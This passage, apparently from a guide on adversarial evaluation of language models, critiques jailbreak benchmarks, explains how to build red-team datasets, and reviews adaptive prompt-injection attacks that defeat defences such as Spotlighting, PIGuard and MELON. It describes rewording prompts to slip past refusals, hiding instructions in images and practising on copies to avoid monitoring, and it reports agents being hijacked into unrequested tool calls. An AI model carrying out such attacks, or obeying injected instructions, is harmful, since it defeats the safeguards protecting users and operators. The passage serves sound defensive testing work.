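Even when datasets take their categories from the same kind of source, the categories may not mean the same thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 models on five benchmarks, including StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, that all drew on companies' usage policies. On fraud, the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.39 on hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 on privacy. A developer could truthfully report that its model did well on one privacy benchmark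 even if another would have ranked it near the bottom. Some of this disagreement probably comes from how each benchmark scores replies.

### An audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, asked whether the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble real attacks. They first examined only the text and found that phrases such as "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions" recur constantly, although someone planning a crime has little reason to reveal that intent to the model.

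They also measured duplication by using a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two lists shows how alike the prompts are, with 1 for identical. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts matched at least one other at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems.

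The comparison with maths problems is a little harsh, because short requests about crime tend to look more alike than maths word problems do. But others had also noticed the repetition. Souly and colleagues counted 24 prompts in AdvBench that ask for bomb-making instructions, and one practitioner interviewed for the CHI study complained that many of AdvBench's prompts differed only superficially.

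For the main experiment, Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicates from AdvBench, which left 207 prompts, and used all 200 of HarmBench's standard behaviours. They had a language model rewrite every prompt to remove the overtly alarming wording while keeping the intent, and tested both versions on ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Mean success, original wording | Mean success, rewritten |
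|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench (standard) | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The researchers used StrongREJECT to check whether the result held on a dataset they had not used to design the rewriting. They left out the 25 prompts that came directly from AdvBench and replaced one of the ten models with its successor. They concluded that models mostly refuse because of the alarming words, and that the datasets therefore make models look safer than they are.

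### Unrealistic data or a strong attack?

The rewriting may instead simply be a strong attack that would have worked just as well on realistic prompts. One would expect a large rise in success in either case.

The low starting figures partly result from how researchers chose the prompts. The AdvBench researchers used requests that most models refused, and Souly and colleagues discarded prompts that current models would answer. Such prompts should have a success rate near zero without an added attack, regardless of their wording.

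Attack success rates can also rise sharply when the alarming words stay in the request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, plain AdvBench requests succeeded against GPT-3.5 only 1.8% of the time. The rate rose to 86.6% when the researchers attached machine-generated strings to the requests and counted a success if any of the strings worked. This is good evidence that the attack was strong, but it is not evidence that the requests were unrealistic.

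The rewriting also changed the prompts in two ways at once, and Golchin and Wetter did not test the changes separately. Their explanation would look right if neutral wording alone had raised success to 80%. If it had raised success only to 15% and the other change accounted for the rest, most of the increase would be due to the attack. Another useful test would start from requests that real attackers had sent. If those already succeeded often and rewriting them added little, that would suggest the datasets were at fault.

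The same model, GPT-5.1, rewrote the prompts and judged the replies. If it wrongly treated a rewritten prompt as keeping its original intent, it might repeat the mistake when judging the reply. But on a sample of 100 replies, its judgments matched the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on whether a reply was unsafe and 94% on whether it was practical. Replies to the rewritten prompts also faced a stricter standard, since they had to be both unsafe and practical to count. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 70 points or more.

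The data are probably unrealistic and the attack is probably strong, with separate evidence for each. Comparing the wording of the prompts with AI companies' misuse reports is enough to show that the prompts don't resemble much real misuse. The attack's success rates show that it is strong, reaching at least 90% on every model after a few more attempts at the prompts that had failed. It is still unknown how much of the rise in success rates comes from the wording alone.

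The criticism applies most to people who send these prompts to a model unaltered and report the refusal rate as a measure of safety. It applies less to people who use them as base prompts and add their own attacks, although alarming phrases left in the prompt could make an attack look weaker than it is. The audit also did not cover HarmBench's contextual behaviours, which Mazeika and colleagues wrote partly to be more realistic.

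### What duplication does to a success rate

If a model refuses one request for bomb-making instructions, it will probably refuse the other 23 in AdvBench. Those 24 prompts therefore provide much less information than 24 unrelated ones. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number in each group of near-duplicates, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If ρ is 0, near-duplicates are as informative as unrelated prompts, and if it is 1, every prompt in a group gets the same result, so the group is only as informative as a single prompt.

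Suppose that AdvBench's 520 prompts fall into groups of five and that ρ is 0.8. Both values are invented. Dividing 520 by 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 shows that the prompts carry as much information as about 124 independent ones. For a measured success rate of 10%, the usual standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 520), or 1.3 percentage points. Replacing 520 with 124 raises it to 2.7 points and widens the 95% confidence interval from roughly 7–13% to 5–15%.

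A smaller effective sample can change the conclusion of a comparison. If the attack success rate is 10% for one model and 15% for another, the difference would be statistically significant in a simple test that treats all 520 prompts as independent. With an effective sample of 124, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The real effect may be smaller than in this example. Golchin and Wetter had 207 prompts left after removing near-duplicates, which implies an average of about 2.5 prompts per group. With the same ρ, the effective sample would be around 235. But the groups vary in size, and uneven groups reduce the effective sample more than equal ones. The value of ρ also has to come from the models' results, since two prompts with similar wording may still get different replies.

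Duplication can also bias the result. A dataset might contain 100 distinct requests, 80 that appear once and 20 that appear in 22 versions each, for a total of 520 prompts. If a model refuses every version of the 20 repeated requests but answers 30 of the other 80, the attack success rate is about 6% per prompt (30 of 520) but 30% per distinct request (30 of 100). Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would make the 6% estimate more precise but no closer to 30%.

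A similar problem arises when researchers develop an attack on some of a dataset's prompts and test it on the rest. If near-duplicates end up in both sets, the attack will seem to work on new requests even though it was developed on near-copies of most of them. Mazeika and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting aside 410 test behaviours and forbidding anyone to tune an attack or defence on them, or on other behaviours with the same meaning.

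### Checks to apply to a dataset

Most of these checks need only the dataset and the paper that describes it.

- Sort the prompts alphabetically, read a hundred in a row and count how many different things they ask for. That gives a better idea of the dataset's size than the number of prompts.
- Find out where the prompts came from. If two datasets both borrow from AdvBench, similar results on the two are weaker confirmation than they appear.
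- Look for the rule that decided what was harmful, and for who applied it and when. Then search for the harms that matter in the system under test. The furniture shop's team would find plenty about hacking in AdvBench but would struggle to find anything about refunds.
- Check whether the makers kept only prompts that models refused. If they did, a low success rate without an added attack is no evidence of safety.
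- See whether there are harmless requests on the same topics. *JailbreakBench* includes 100 of them, and a model that refuses those too may be reacting to keywords.
- Look at how the makers filtered the prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scoring methods disagreed most about replies to prompts that a toxicity filter had selected. They disagreed least where the makers had chosen specific, answerable requests.
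- Ask what a correct answer would be worth to an attacker. If an hour of searching would produce the same answer, the dataset tests whether safeguards hold and not whether the model adds to the danger.
- Read the section on limitations, if there is one. Only 34% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed said which risks they left out. Common gaps include long conversations and languages other than English.
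- Note when the dataset became public, because a model may have seen the prompts in training. One test is to write a few dozen new prompts with the same intents and a similar tone. If the model refuses the published prompts much more often than the new ones, it may have learned to recognise the dataset.

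## Building new adversarial test data

A team can write a few dozen new prompts to check a published dataset in an afternoon, but writing several hundred that resemble real attacks takes far longer. Some of the obstacles remain regardless of budget.

### Why good data stay scarce

Few people know both how to get past a model's safeguards and how to tell whether the answer is dangerous. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced red teamers 30 minutes to get each harmful answer. That was usually enough for general harms, but not for questions about dangerous biology, in which the red teamers had no technical experience. The researchers dropped the limit for those questions and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work on 43 questions, when the red teamers had succeeded on about half.

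Some test data is illegal to create. A tester who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of a child has made illegal material, and *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) found that criminal liability may extend to developers, researchers and company representatives. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) advises companies to test with lawful proxies, meaning related content and scenarios they can legally produce. However, a safeguard that blocks a proxy may not block the illegal material it stands in for. The Technology Coalition also advises companies to plan how they will report illegal material, since a test can produce some by accident.

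Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that some US states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing this material, but stricter federal laws still apply. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a "safe harbor" to protect companies acting in good faith, but testers would still risk federal prosecution without a similar protection in federal law.

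Other material is legal to write but risky to share. On legal advice, Li and colleagues removed every model reply from their dataset before publishing it. They also removed many of the conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the public version has the least data on the topics where the harm could be worst.

AI companies hold the best records of real attacks and keep most of them private. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) give some idea of what these records contain. Most came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and from testers at the UK and US government AI institutes. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer, and some combined several tactics. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, outsiders who build a similar collection may lose their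 accounts or face legal action, because company policies forbid jailbreaking even for research.

Finally, developers can train their models to refuse the prompts in a published dataset. The dataset then no longer works as a test, and somebody has to write new prompts.

### Four sources of attacks

A team can pay experts to write attacks, run a contest, take them from records of real use, or have a model generate them.

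| | Expert writing | Contests | Logs of real use | Generation by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for each attack | Low for each attack, after paying for prizes, software and staff | Low for the company that holds them; outsiders rarely get access | Very low for each prompt |
| Realism | Good if the writers know the field | Real ingenuity, but the organisers choose the goals | Highest, for people who use that product | Depends on the examples the model starts from |
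| Coverage | Limited to what the writers know | Uneven, since entrants choose where to spend their effort | Only what people have already tried | Many wordings, few new ideas |
| Typical defect | Writers with similar backgrounds | Near-copies of winning attacks | Personal data and unclear intent | Wrong labels and implausible prompts |

Expert red teamers wrote the prompts for Li and colleagues' dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. One red teamer attempted each request, and if the attempt succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked apparent successes, and if the reviewer rejected one, a third red teamer tried again. GPT-4o made a final check. The resulting dataset contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations.

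The red teamers succeeded on 52% to 88% of 240 HarmBench behaviours, depending on the defence. On the three defences where the researchers also ran six automated attacks, those attacks together succeeded on 8% to 68%. A successful human attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, so the published conversations took well over 100 hours, not counting failed attempts and reviews. All the red teamers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada. The dataset contains only successful attacks, mostly against defences added to one small model, so it can't be used to learn which tactics usually fail.

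*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that offered $40,000 in prizes for hidden instructions that would make an agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user. The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is less than $5 in prize money per success, though the organisers also had to build 41 scenarios and pay for 13 models to respond.

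The organisers removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so many of the 8,648 may be near-copies. Entrants also saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker seldom has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, although a more skilful attacker could still do better.

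*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts and responses. Its makers used software to find jailbreak tactics in logs of real chatbot conversations, sort them into about 5,700 clusters and combine them into new, synthetic prompts. This gives researchers far more prompts than they could copy from the logs, but it loses the rest of each attacker's session, including how they split up a job and what they did after a refusal.

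**Generation by a model.** A well-trained model may refuse even to translate a harmful request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid this by replacing the harmful words with labelled gaps. One model translates the remaining sentence and fills the gaps, and a different model checks the result. They also fill the same gaps with innocent words to make harmless prompts, which test whether the target model refuses too much. They produced 216,486 prompts in 60 languages from 200 HarmBench behaviours, and 1.8 million in 44 languages from another 2,500 English prompts.

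Safety experts who between them spoke 11 of these languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A model may be right to refuse a prompt whose "harmless" label the experts disputed, but the test will count the refusal as overcautious.

The dataset also reveals less than its number of prompts suggests. Each HarmBench behaviour has up to 15 harmful variants in each of 60 languages, or up to 900 in all, so the 200 behaviours produce up to 180,000 prompts. If the correlation between results for variants of the same behaviour were only 0.1, the 180,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones, by the effective sample size formula used earlier for AdvBench. They still cover only 200 behaviours, so anything missing from the original list is missing in every language.

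### What followed Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

Newer datasets have mostly replaced the paid experts with models or contest entrants. *MultiBreak* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned three open models to write conversations of two to six turns, capped at six to control costs. This makes long attacks cheap to produce, but coverage is uneven. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reused the dataset and had to drop espionage and tax evasion, which had 18 and 26 attacks respectively. It also merged self-harm into hate speech, though the two are very different problems for a safety team. It used only the last message of each conversation, so it did not test multi-turn attacks.

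Contests increasingly target AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) selected 4,700 attacks from one contest, covering 44 settings where an agent might work. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attackers had a single turn and could not adapt to the agent's response. These datasets are larger and cover newer kinds of system, but Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks is still useful as a record of how people persist after a refusal, partly because the red teamers explained their choices in notes.

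### Why translating English prompts falls short

Translating English prompts is the cheapest way to test a model in Korean, but the translations cover only the harms that the English writers thought of. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed argued that multilingual is not the same as multicultural. For example, many Korean tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit, called *jeonse*, which fraudsters try to steal. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench* that translating generic English prompts would not uncover this fraud. Disinformation also varies from place to place, so *Anecdoctoring* (2025) starts from local fact-checks, which make the prompts easier to update.

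Even a correct translation may not be something a local person would write. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of English prompts, then wrote a second version that fitted local culture and usage. With both versions, researchers can check whether the language or the local content affects a model's response.

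Choi and colleagues built 5,500 test cases for ten countries, each with one language. For every country they used 25 types of harm common to all ten and 25 local ones. A model with web search proposed the local types and wrote the base prompts, and two native speakers per country chose the best. An attacker model then disguised each country's 150 base prompts in three ways. Another 100 cases per country hide a cultural mistake inside an ordinary request, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death.

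Across ten leading models, the average attack success rate was 34.5% for the United States, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. The researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on other models, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary attack would succeed. The attacker model may also have written better attacks in some languages than in others, which makes the countries harder to compare. The models are easier to compare because they all received the same prompts. Their attack success rates ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3.

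Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models developed for particular countries. Some had low attack success rates because they gave irrelevant or incoherent replies. CroissantLLM, a French model, had a rate of 8.0% but scored near chance on a general knowledge test. A team testing in a less common language should therefore count irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from refusals.

**English and Korean.** *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of language from that of setting. Of its 1,235 tasks, 670 referred to particular places or institutions. These came in four versions, with an American or a Korean setting, each in English and in Korean. Native Korean speakers translated the prompts and replaced American references with Korean equivalents, without using AI tools.

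The replies were less harmful in the Korean setting, although the researchers had expected it to get past safeguards designed around American examples. Switching the language to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4.

Part of the reason was that red teamers had refined the attacks through repeated attempts against American-centred models, and some of what made them work may have been lost in translation. When Lee and colleagues removed the disguises and asked directly, the average difference in compliance between the two languages almost disappeared. Closed models still complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean, but open models complied 6.0 points more often. A developer that had only translated its best English attacks could have wrongly concluded that open models were safer in Korean than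 in English.

Neuwinger and colleagues found that the effect of translating harmful requests depends on the model. Olmo 3.1 answered none of the original English HarmBench requests but 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama 3.3's rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Adding local names and institutions made attacks less successful against most models but exposed failures that the generic versions missed, so local prompts are still worth writing.

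The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise that IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran in late 2024. In it, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, looked for cultural bias in four models. The organisers first held workshops in which the experts listed the main biases in their own countries. Experts from India added caste to the standard categories, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. The organisers then designed a scoring system, trained annotators and analysed the results.

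The experts submitted 2,209 replies as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335. Another 308 people took part online, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions. Annotators rejected about four in ten submissions in each round, so a team that skips this check may end up with many false findings.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes, but without the number of attempts in each language, we can't calculate success rates. IMDA also acknowledges that participants' language skills influenced the share. Participants needed only one message for 86.1% of the successes, but the scoring system encouraged short attacks, partly because they are easier to turn into benchmarks.

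In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps in seven tasks. One participant needed 58 techniques and over an hour in English but succeeded with the first question in Khmer. This is a single example, and if the English attempt came first, practice on the same app could have helped with the Khmer one. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the later report also found greater weakness in regional languages overall.

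### Publishing the data or keeping it private

If a dataset is public, other people can find its mistakes. Other researchers could count the near-duplicates in AdvBench only because it was published. But attackers can also use published attacks, and developers can train models on them. This contamination makes a model look safer than it is, just as it makes models look more capable than they are in most other benchmarks.

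*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, which screen requests for harm, on public prompts and 145 new ones. The best model overall classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Contamination, where test prompts appear in a model's training data, may explain part of the gap, but many of the new prompts were also harder to recognise as harmful because they were framed as business or research requests.

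Keeping a dataset private only partly solves the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways in which a test can leak:

- The model trains on the test itself.
- It trains on the material from which someone wrote the test.
- It trains on later information that gives away the answers.
- It trains on many similar examples and learns the pattern.
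- An agent finds the answers during the test.

A private test set prevents only the first of these problems. Of the others, learning the pattern is probably the greatest concern for attack prompts, because a model can learn to refuse a familiar style of request without becoming safer in general.

Neuwinger and colleagues kept every variant of a test prompt out of their training data, but made the training and test sets with the same method. After training, attack success against one version of the Apertus model fell from 10.3% to 1.4% on their HarmBench prompts. On two outside tests, one score improved from 0.7 to 0.1, but the other, which measures toxic text, worsened from 4.7 to 5.8. These results suggest that any improvement should also be checked against data that someone else made with a different method. They don't prove that the model merely learned the style of the training data,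 because the tests measure different things.

As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published their test environments and 95 attacks, gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models, and gave the UK and US government institutes everything. They also offer to test other people's models on a private set of 2,679 attacks. The 95 public attacks all worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models in the contest. This makes them safer to publish, but it also means that resisting them is very little evidence that a closed model is secure.

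Another option is to replace the data on a schedule. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates from new contests, and the organisers of the 2025 agent contest intend to refresh their private leaderboard in the same way. Replacing the prompts makes progress harder to follow, because a higher attack success rate could mean a weaker model or stronger attacks. Testing at least one unchanged model on both the old and the new prompts helps distinguish these explanations.

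Teams should decide early whether to publish their test data. Entrants to the contest in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) agreed at sign-up that the organisers could release their submissions. If much of the data must stay private, the team can still publish its harm list, its method, the error rate that checkers found and a sample of prompts. Outsiders can use these to judge whether the test was reasonable, though not to verify a score.

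### A procedure for one application

The furniture shop's team wrote forty requests for its refund agent. With two or three weeks and a few colleagues, the team could build a better set. The quantities below are illustrative.

1. **Draft a harm list.** Ask the people who handle refunds, fraud and complaints what has gone wrong before. Write down about eight harms, with who would suffer from each and exactly what the agent would have to do for it to count as a failure.

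2. **Collect seeds.** Gather ten examples of each harm from past fraud cases, customer messages with the personal details removed, and colleagues who try to cheat the agent. If many customers write in Polish, have Polish speakers write some from scratch. Give each of the 80 seeds a harmless twin, such as a request to refund a sofa that the customer really did return.

3. **Vary them.** Have a model rewrite each seed in five ways, for example by changing the tone or spreading the request over several messages. Change one thing at a time, so that the team can tell what made the difference. This gives 480 attacks, including the originals.

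4. **Remove near-duplicates.** Software that compares meaning will find repeats that an exact match would miss. Read the closest pairs before deleting any, because "I returned it" and "I never returned it" look similar but need opposite responses from the agent.

5. **Have experts check the rest.** Two people who know the refund rules should separately decide whether each prompt is plausible and has the right label. Choi and colleagues discarded a candidate if either of their checkers found it invalid, which is a sensible rule here too. Check the harmless twins just as carefully.

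6. **Hold some back.** Set aside 20 of the 80 seeds with all their variants and twins, and don't show them to anyone who works on the agent. Splitting the prompts at random would put versions of the same seed on both sides. Twenty seeds is still a small test. With one attack from each, the agent could resist all 20 and still have a true failure rate as high as 14% on similar requests.

7. **Record provenance.** For every prompt, note the seed, the author or model that wrote it, the date, the language and who checked it. *SoK* (2025) merged 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and kept a source label for each, so a user can leave out a source that turns out to be faulty. Also note which outside companies' models have received the prompt, since a test of a hosted model sends the prompt to that company's servers. If developers may have trained on the held-back prompts, write new ones.

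## Keeping pace with new attacks

Results from even a carefully built test set go out of date. The furniture shop's agent may resist every attack in March and still fail in June, even if nobody at the shop has changed anything.

### How a result goes out of date

Attackers learn from what works. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, measured this using 16 AI agents that wrote prompt injections, observed how the target model responded and shared notes. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request. With agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, the target, Gemini 3.8 Flash, withstood 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the agents kept no record of earlier successes, but in only 5% when they could save each successful strategy for later scenarios.

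Attackers also get better models. Gemini 3.7 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 82% of scenarios when the attacking agents ran on the same model, but in only 31% when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon. An accurate result from before Argon existed could therefore have become misleading soon afterwards.

The product changes too. If the shop starts letting customers send photos of damaged sofas, someone can put instructions in a photo, which earlier text tests don't cover. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker model that learned to place such instructions inside realistic images, including one of a coffee shop receipt.

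*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies update many influential models without telling anyone, so outsiders may not know which version they tested. An update can also fix one weakness and leave others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted the universal jailbreaks its experts found in successive models, including only those that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number for biology fell from 10 to 0, but the other four fields had about as many as before, or more. A customer who retested only biology would have thought the new version much safer.

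### The attacker moves second

A static test set can't keep up with these changes because its attacks predate the latest defence. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations measured how much this matters. They released their results in October 2025 and presented them at USENIX Security in 2026.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either static attacks or automated ones that were not adapted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

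All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidates, scores the target's response to each, selects the most promising and updates the approach for the next round. In the earlier hotel example, the owner might write eight versions of the hidden instruction. All eight fail, but two get the hotel a longer description, so the owner bases the next eight on those two.

Scoring is difficult because most early attempts fail. An attacker who learns only that every attempt failed has to guess what to try next. In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

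The attacks come in four families, which differ mainly in how they produce new candidates:

- Gradient methods use the target's weights to calculate which tokens to replace.
- Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The model gets five tries at a time and sees its score after each, and training then makes successful approaches more likely.
- Search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model write variations on the better ones. Here it could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
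- Human attackers read the response and think of something else to try.

The defences also fall into four types, including prompting, training and filters. Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting, for example, marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to concentrate on it. Training defences teach the model to resist known attacks. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained this way. Static attacks reportedly succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Filters, such as PIGuard, are separate models that screen text for injections.

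The fourth type relies on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the data. With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, the search attack got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked. When the researchers gave the attacker full details of MELON, the attack found injections that acted differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

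The table gives success rates on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks such as answering email.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

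Against GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly. The search attack does reveal differences, some of which favour the defences. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard each held its success rate to about half. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger attack budget would overcome this resistance. PIGuard also interfered with ordinary tasks, as Gemini completed only 39% of them with it, compared with 74% without it.

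*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison for seven of the defences on a small Qwen model. It also concluded that a defence chosen because it did well against static attacks can fail once an attacker adapts to it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. After each attempt, contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. For each challenge, at least one contestant succeeded. On the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the search attack, the search succeeded on 69% and the contestants collectively on 100%.

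The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as a human success if anyone managed it, sometimes out of hundreds who tried, while the search had one run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. The collective figure matters more for a popular product, because many people will attack it and one successful attack can spread. For a company choosing between one human tester and an automated search, the individual figures are more useful, and they are much closer to the search's result.

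The share of submissions that succeeded is less informative. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. The difference may not mean that Spotlighting made the model easier to attack, because contestants earned more points for shorter attacks and often resubmitted ones that had already worked.

### Why the problem is harder than it used to be

Researchers working on image classifiers had already learned to test defences with adaptive attacks. Rando and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study of 12 defences, argue that the same kind of problem is harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models.

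In the standard image problem, an attacker changes each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. The goal and the limit are both exact. With a language model, the goal is often a vaguely defined "harmful" reply and the attacker can type anything, so two teams can test the same defence and disagree about whether an attack was allowed.

Image attacks were also easier to find, because software could calculate how to adjust each pixel and reliably found stronger attacks than people did. Words can't be adjusted in small steps, so the same calculations work poorly on text, and the strongest attacks often come from people. This makes defense harder, because developers can't train a model on the strongest attacks if they can't generate them automatically.

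Evaluation has also become less reliable. If a defence filters replies with the same model that later judges them, it gets a perfect score by definition. When a company changes a hosted model, other researchers can't repeat an earlier experiment on it.

Rando and colleagues also discuss views that differ from theirs. One is that stopping jailbreaks may be simpler than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whereas a classifier must get every image right. Another is that a safeguard may be good enough if it usually works, though this applies better to fraud than to rare, catastrophic harms.

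They recommend that researchers who want scientific progress study narrower problems with exact definitions. Kurakin and colleagues similarly defined the attacker's goal as one particular tool call, such as logging invented blood pressure readings during a conversation about tutoring. Software can check whether that happened, so nobody has to judge what counts as harm. However, it may be easier to get a model to log a blood pressure reading than to empty a bank account, so the success rates probably overstate how often a dangerous attack would work.

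### From one defence to a whole product

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power, and test most of the defences one at a time. Both choices make sense for finding out whether a defence can fail. A company also needs to know how long the attack takes, whether anyone would notice, and what happens when several defences work together.

Many of the attacks were quick. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini with MELON, the median was 110. The number of queries matters if someone monitors the product, because each attempt could get the attacker's account closed. If the chance of that is 5% per attempt, an attacker who needs 13 attempts has a 51% chance of finishing, while one who needs 110 has a 0.4% chance. Monitoring therefore adds much more to a defence that takes many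 attempts to beat than to one that fails quickly.

The calculation assumes that the attacker practises on the monitored product, but an attacker can sometimes practise on a copy instead. Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker model a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising there, it attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including getting an expensive item for 50 cents. The copy does have to be fairly close. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that injections developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. But the hotel owner can get a close copy by opening an account with the assistant the traveller uses.

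Adding defences helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests, because they can miss the same attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested one filter that blocked all 100 prompts carrying a machine-generated string of text and none of 100 prompts in fluent language. A second filter with the same weakness would add nothing against the fluent prompts. Nasr and colleagues also say that their attacks got past combinations of filters. A red team should attack the full set of defences at once, because testing each layer separately doesn't show which mistakes they share.

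Anthropic has some of the best evidence that layered defenses can work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens every conversation with a low-compute check on the model's internal states and sends suspicious ones to a more thorough check. The system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no red teamer found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

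However, that result depends on who was testing. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme also failed to find such a jailbreak in an earlier version of the system, but experts outside the programme found several with automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Defences that have survived so far

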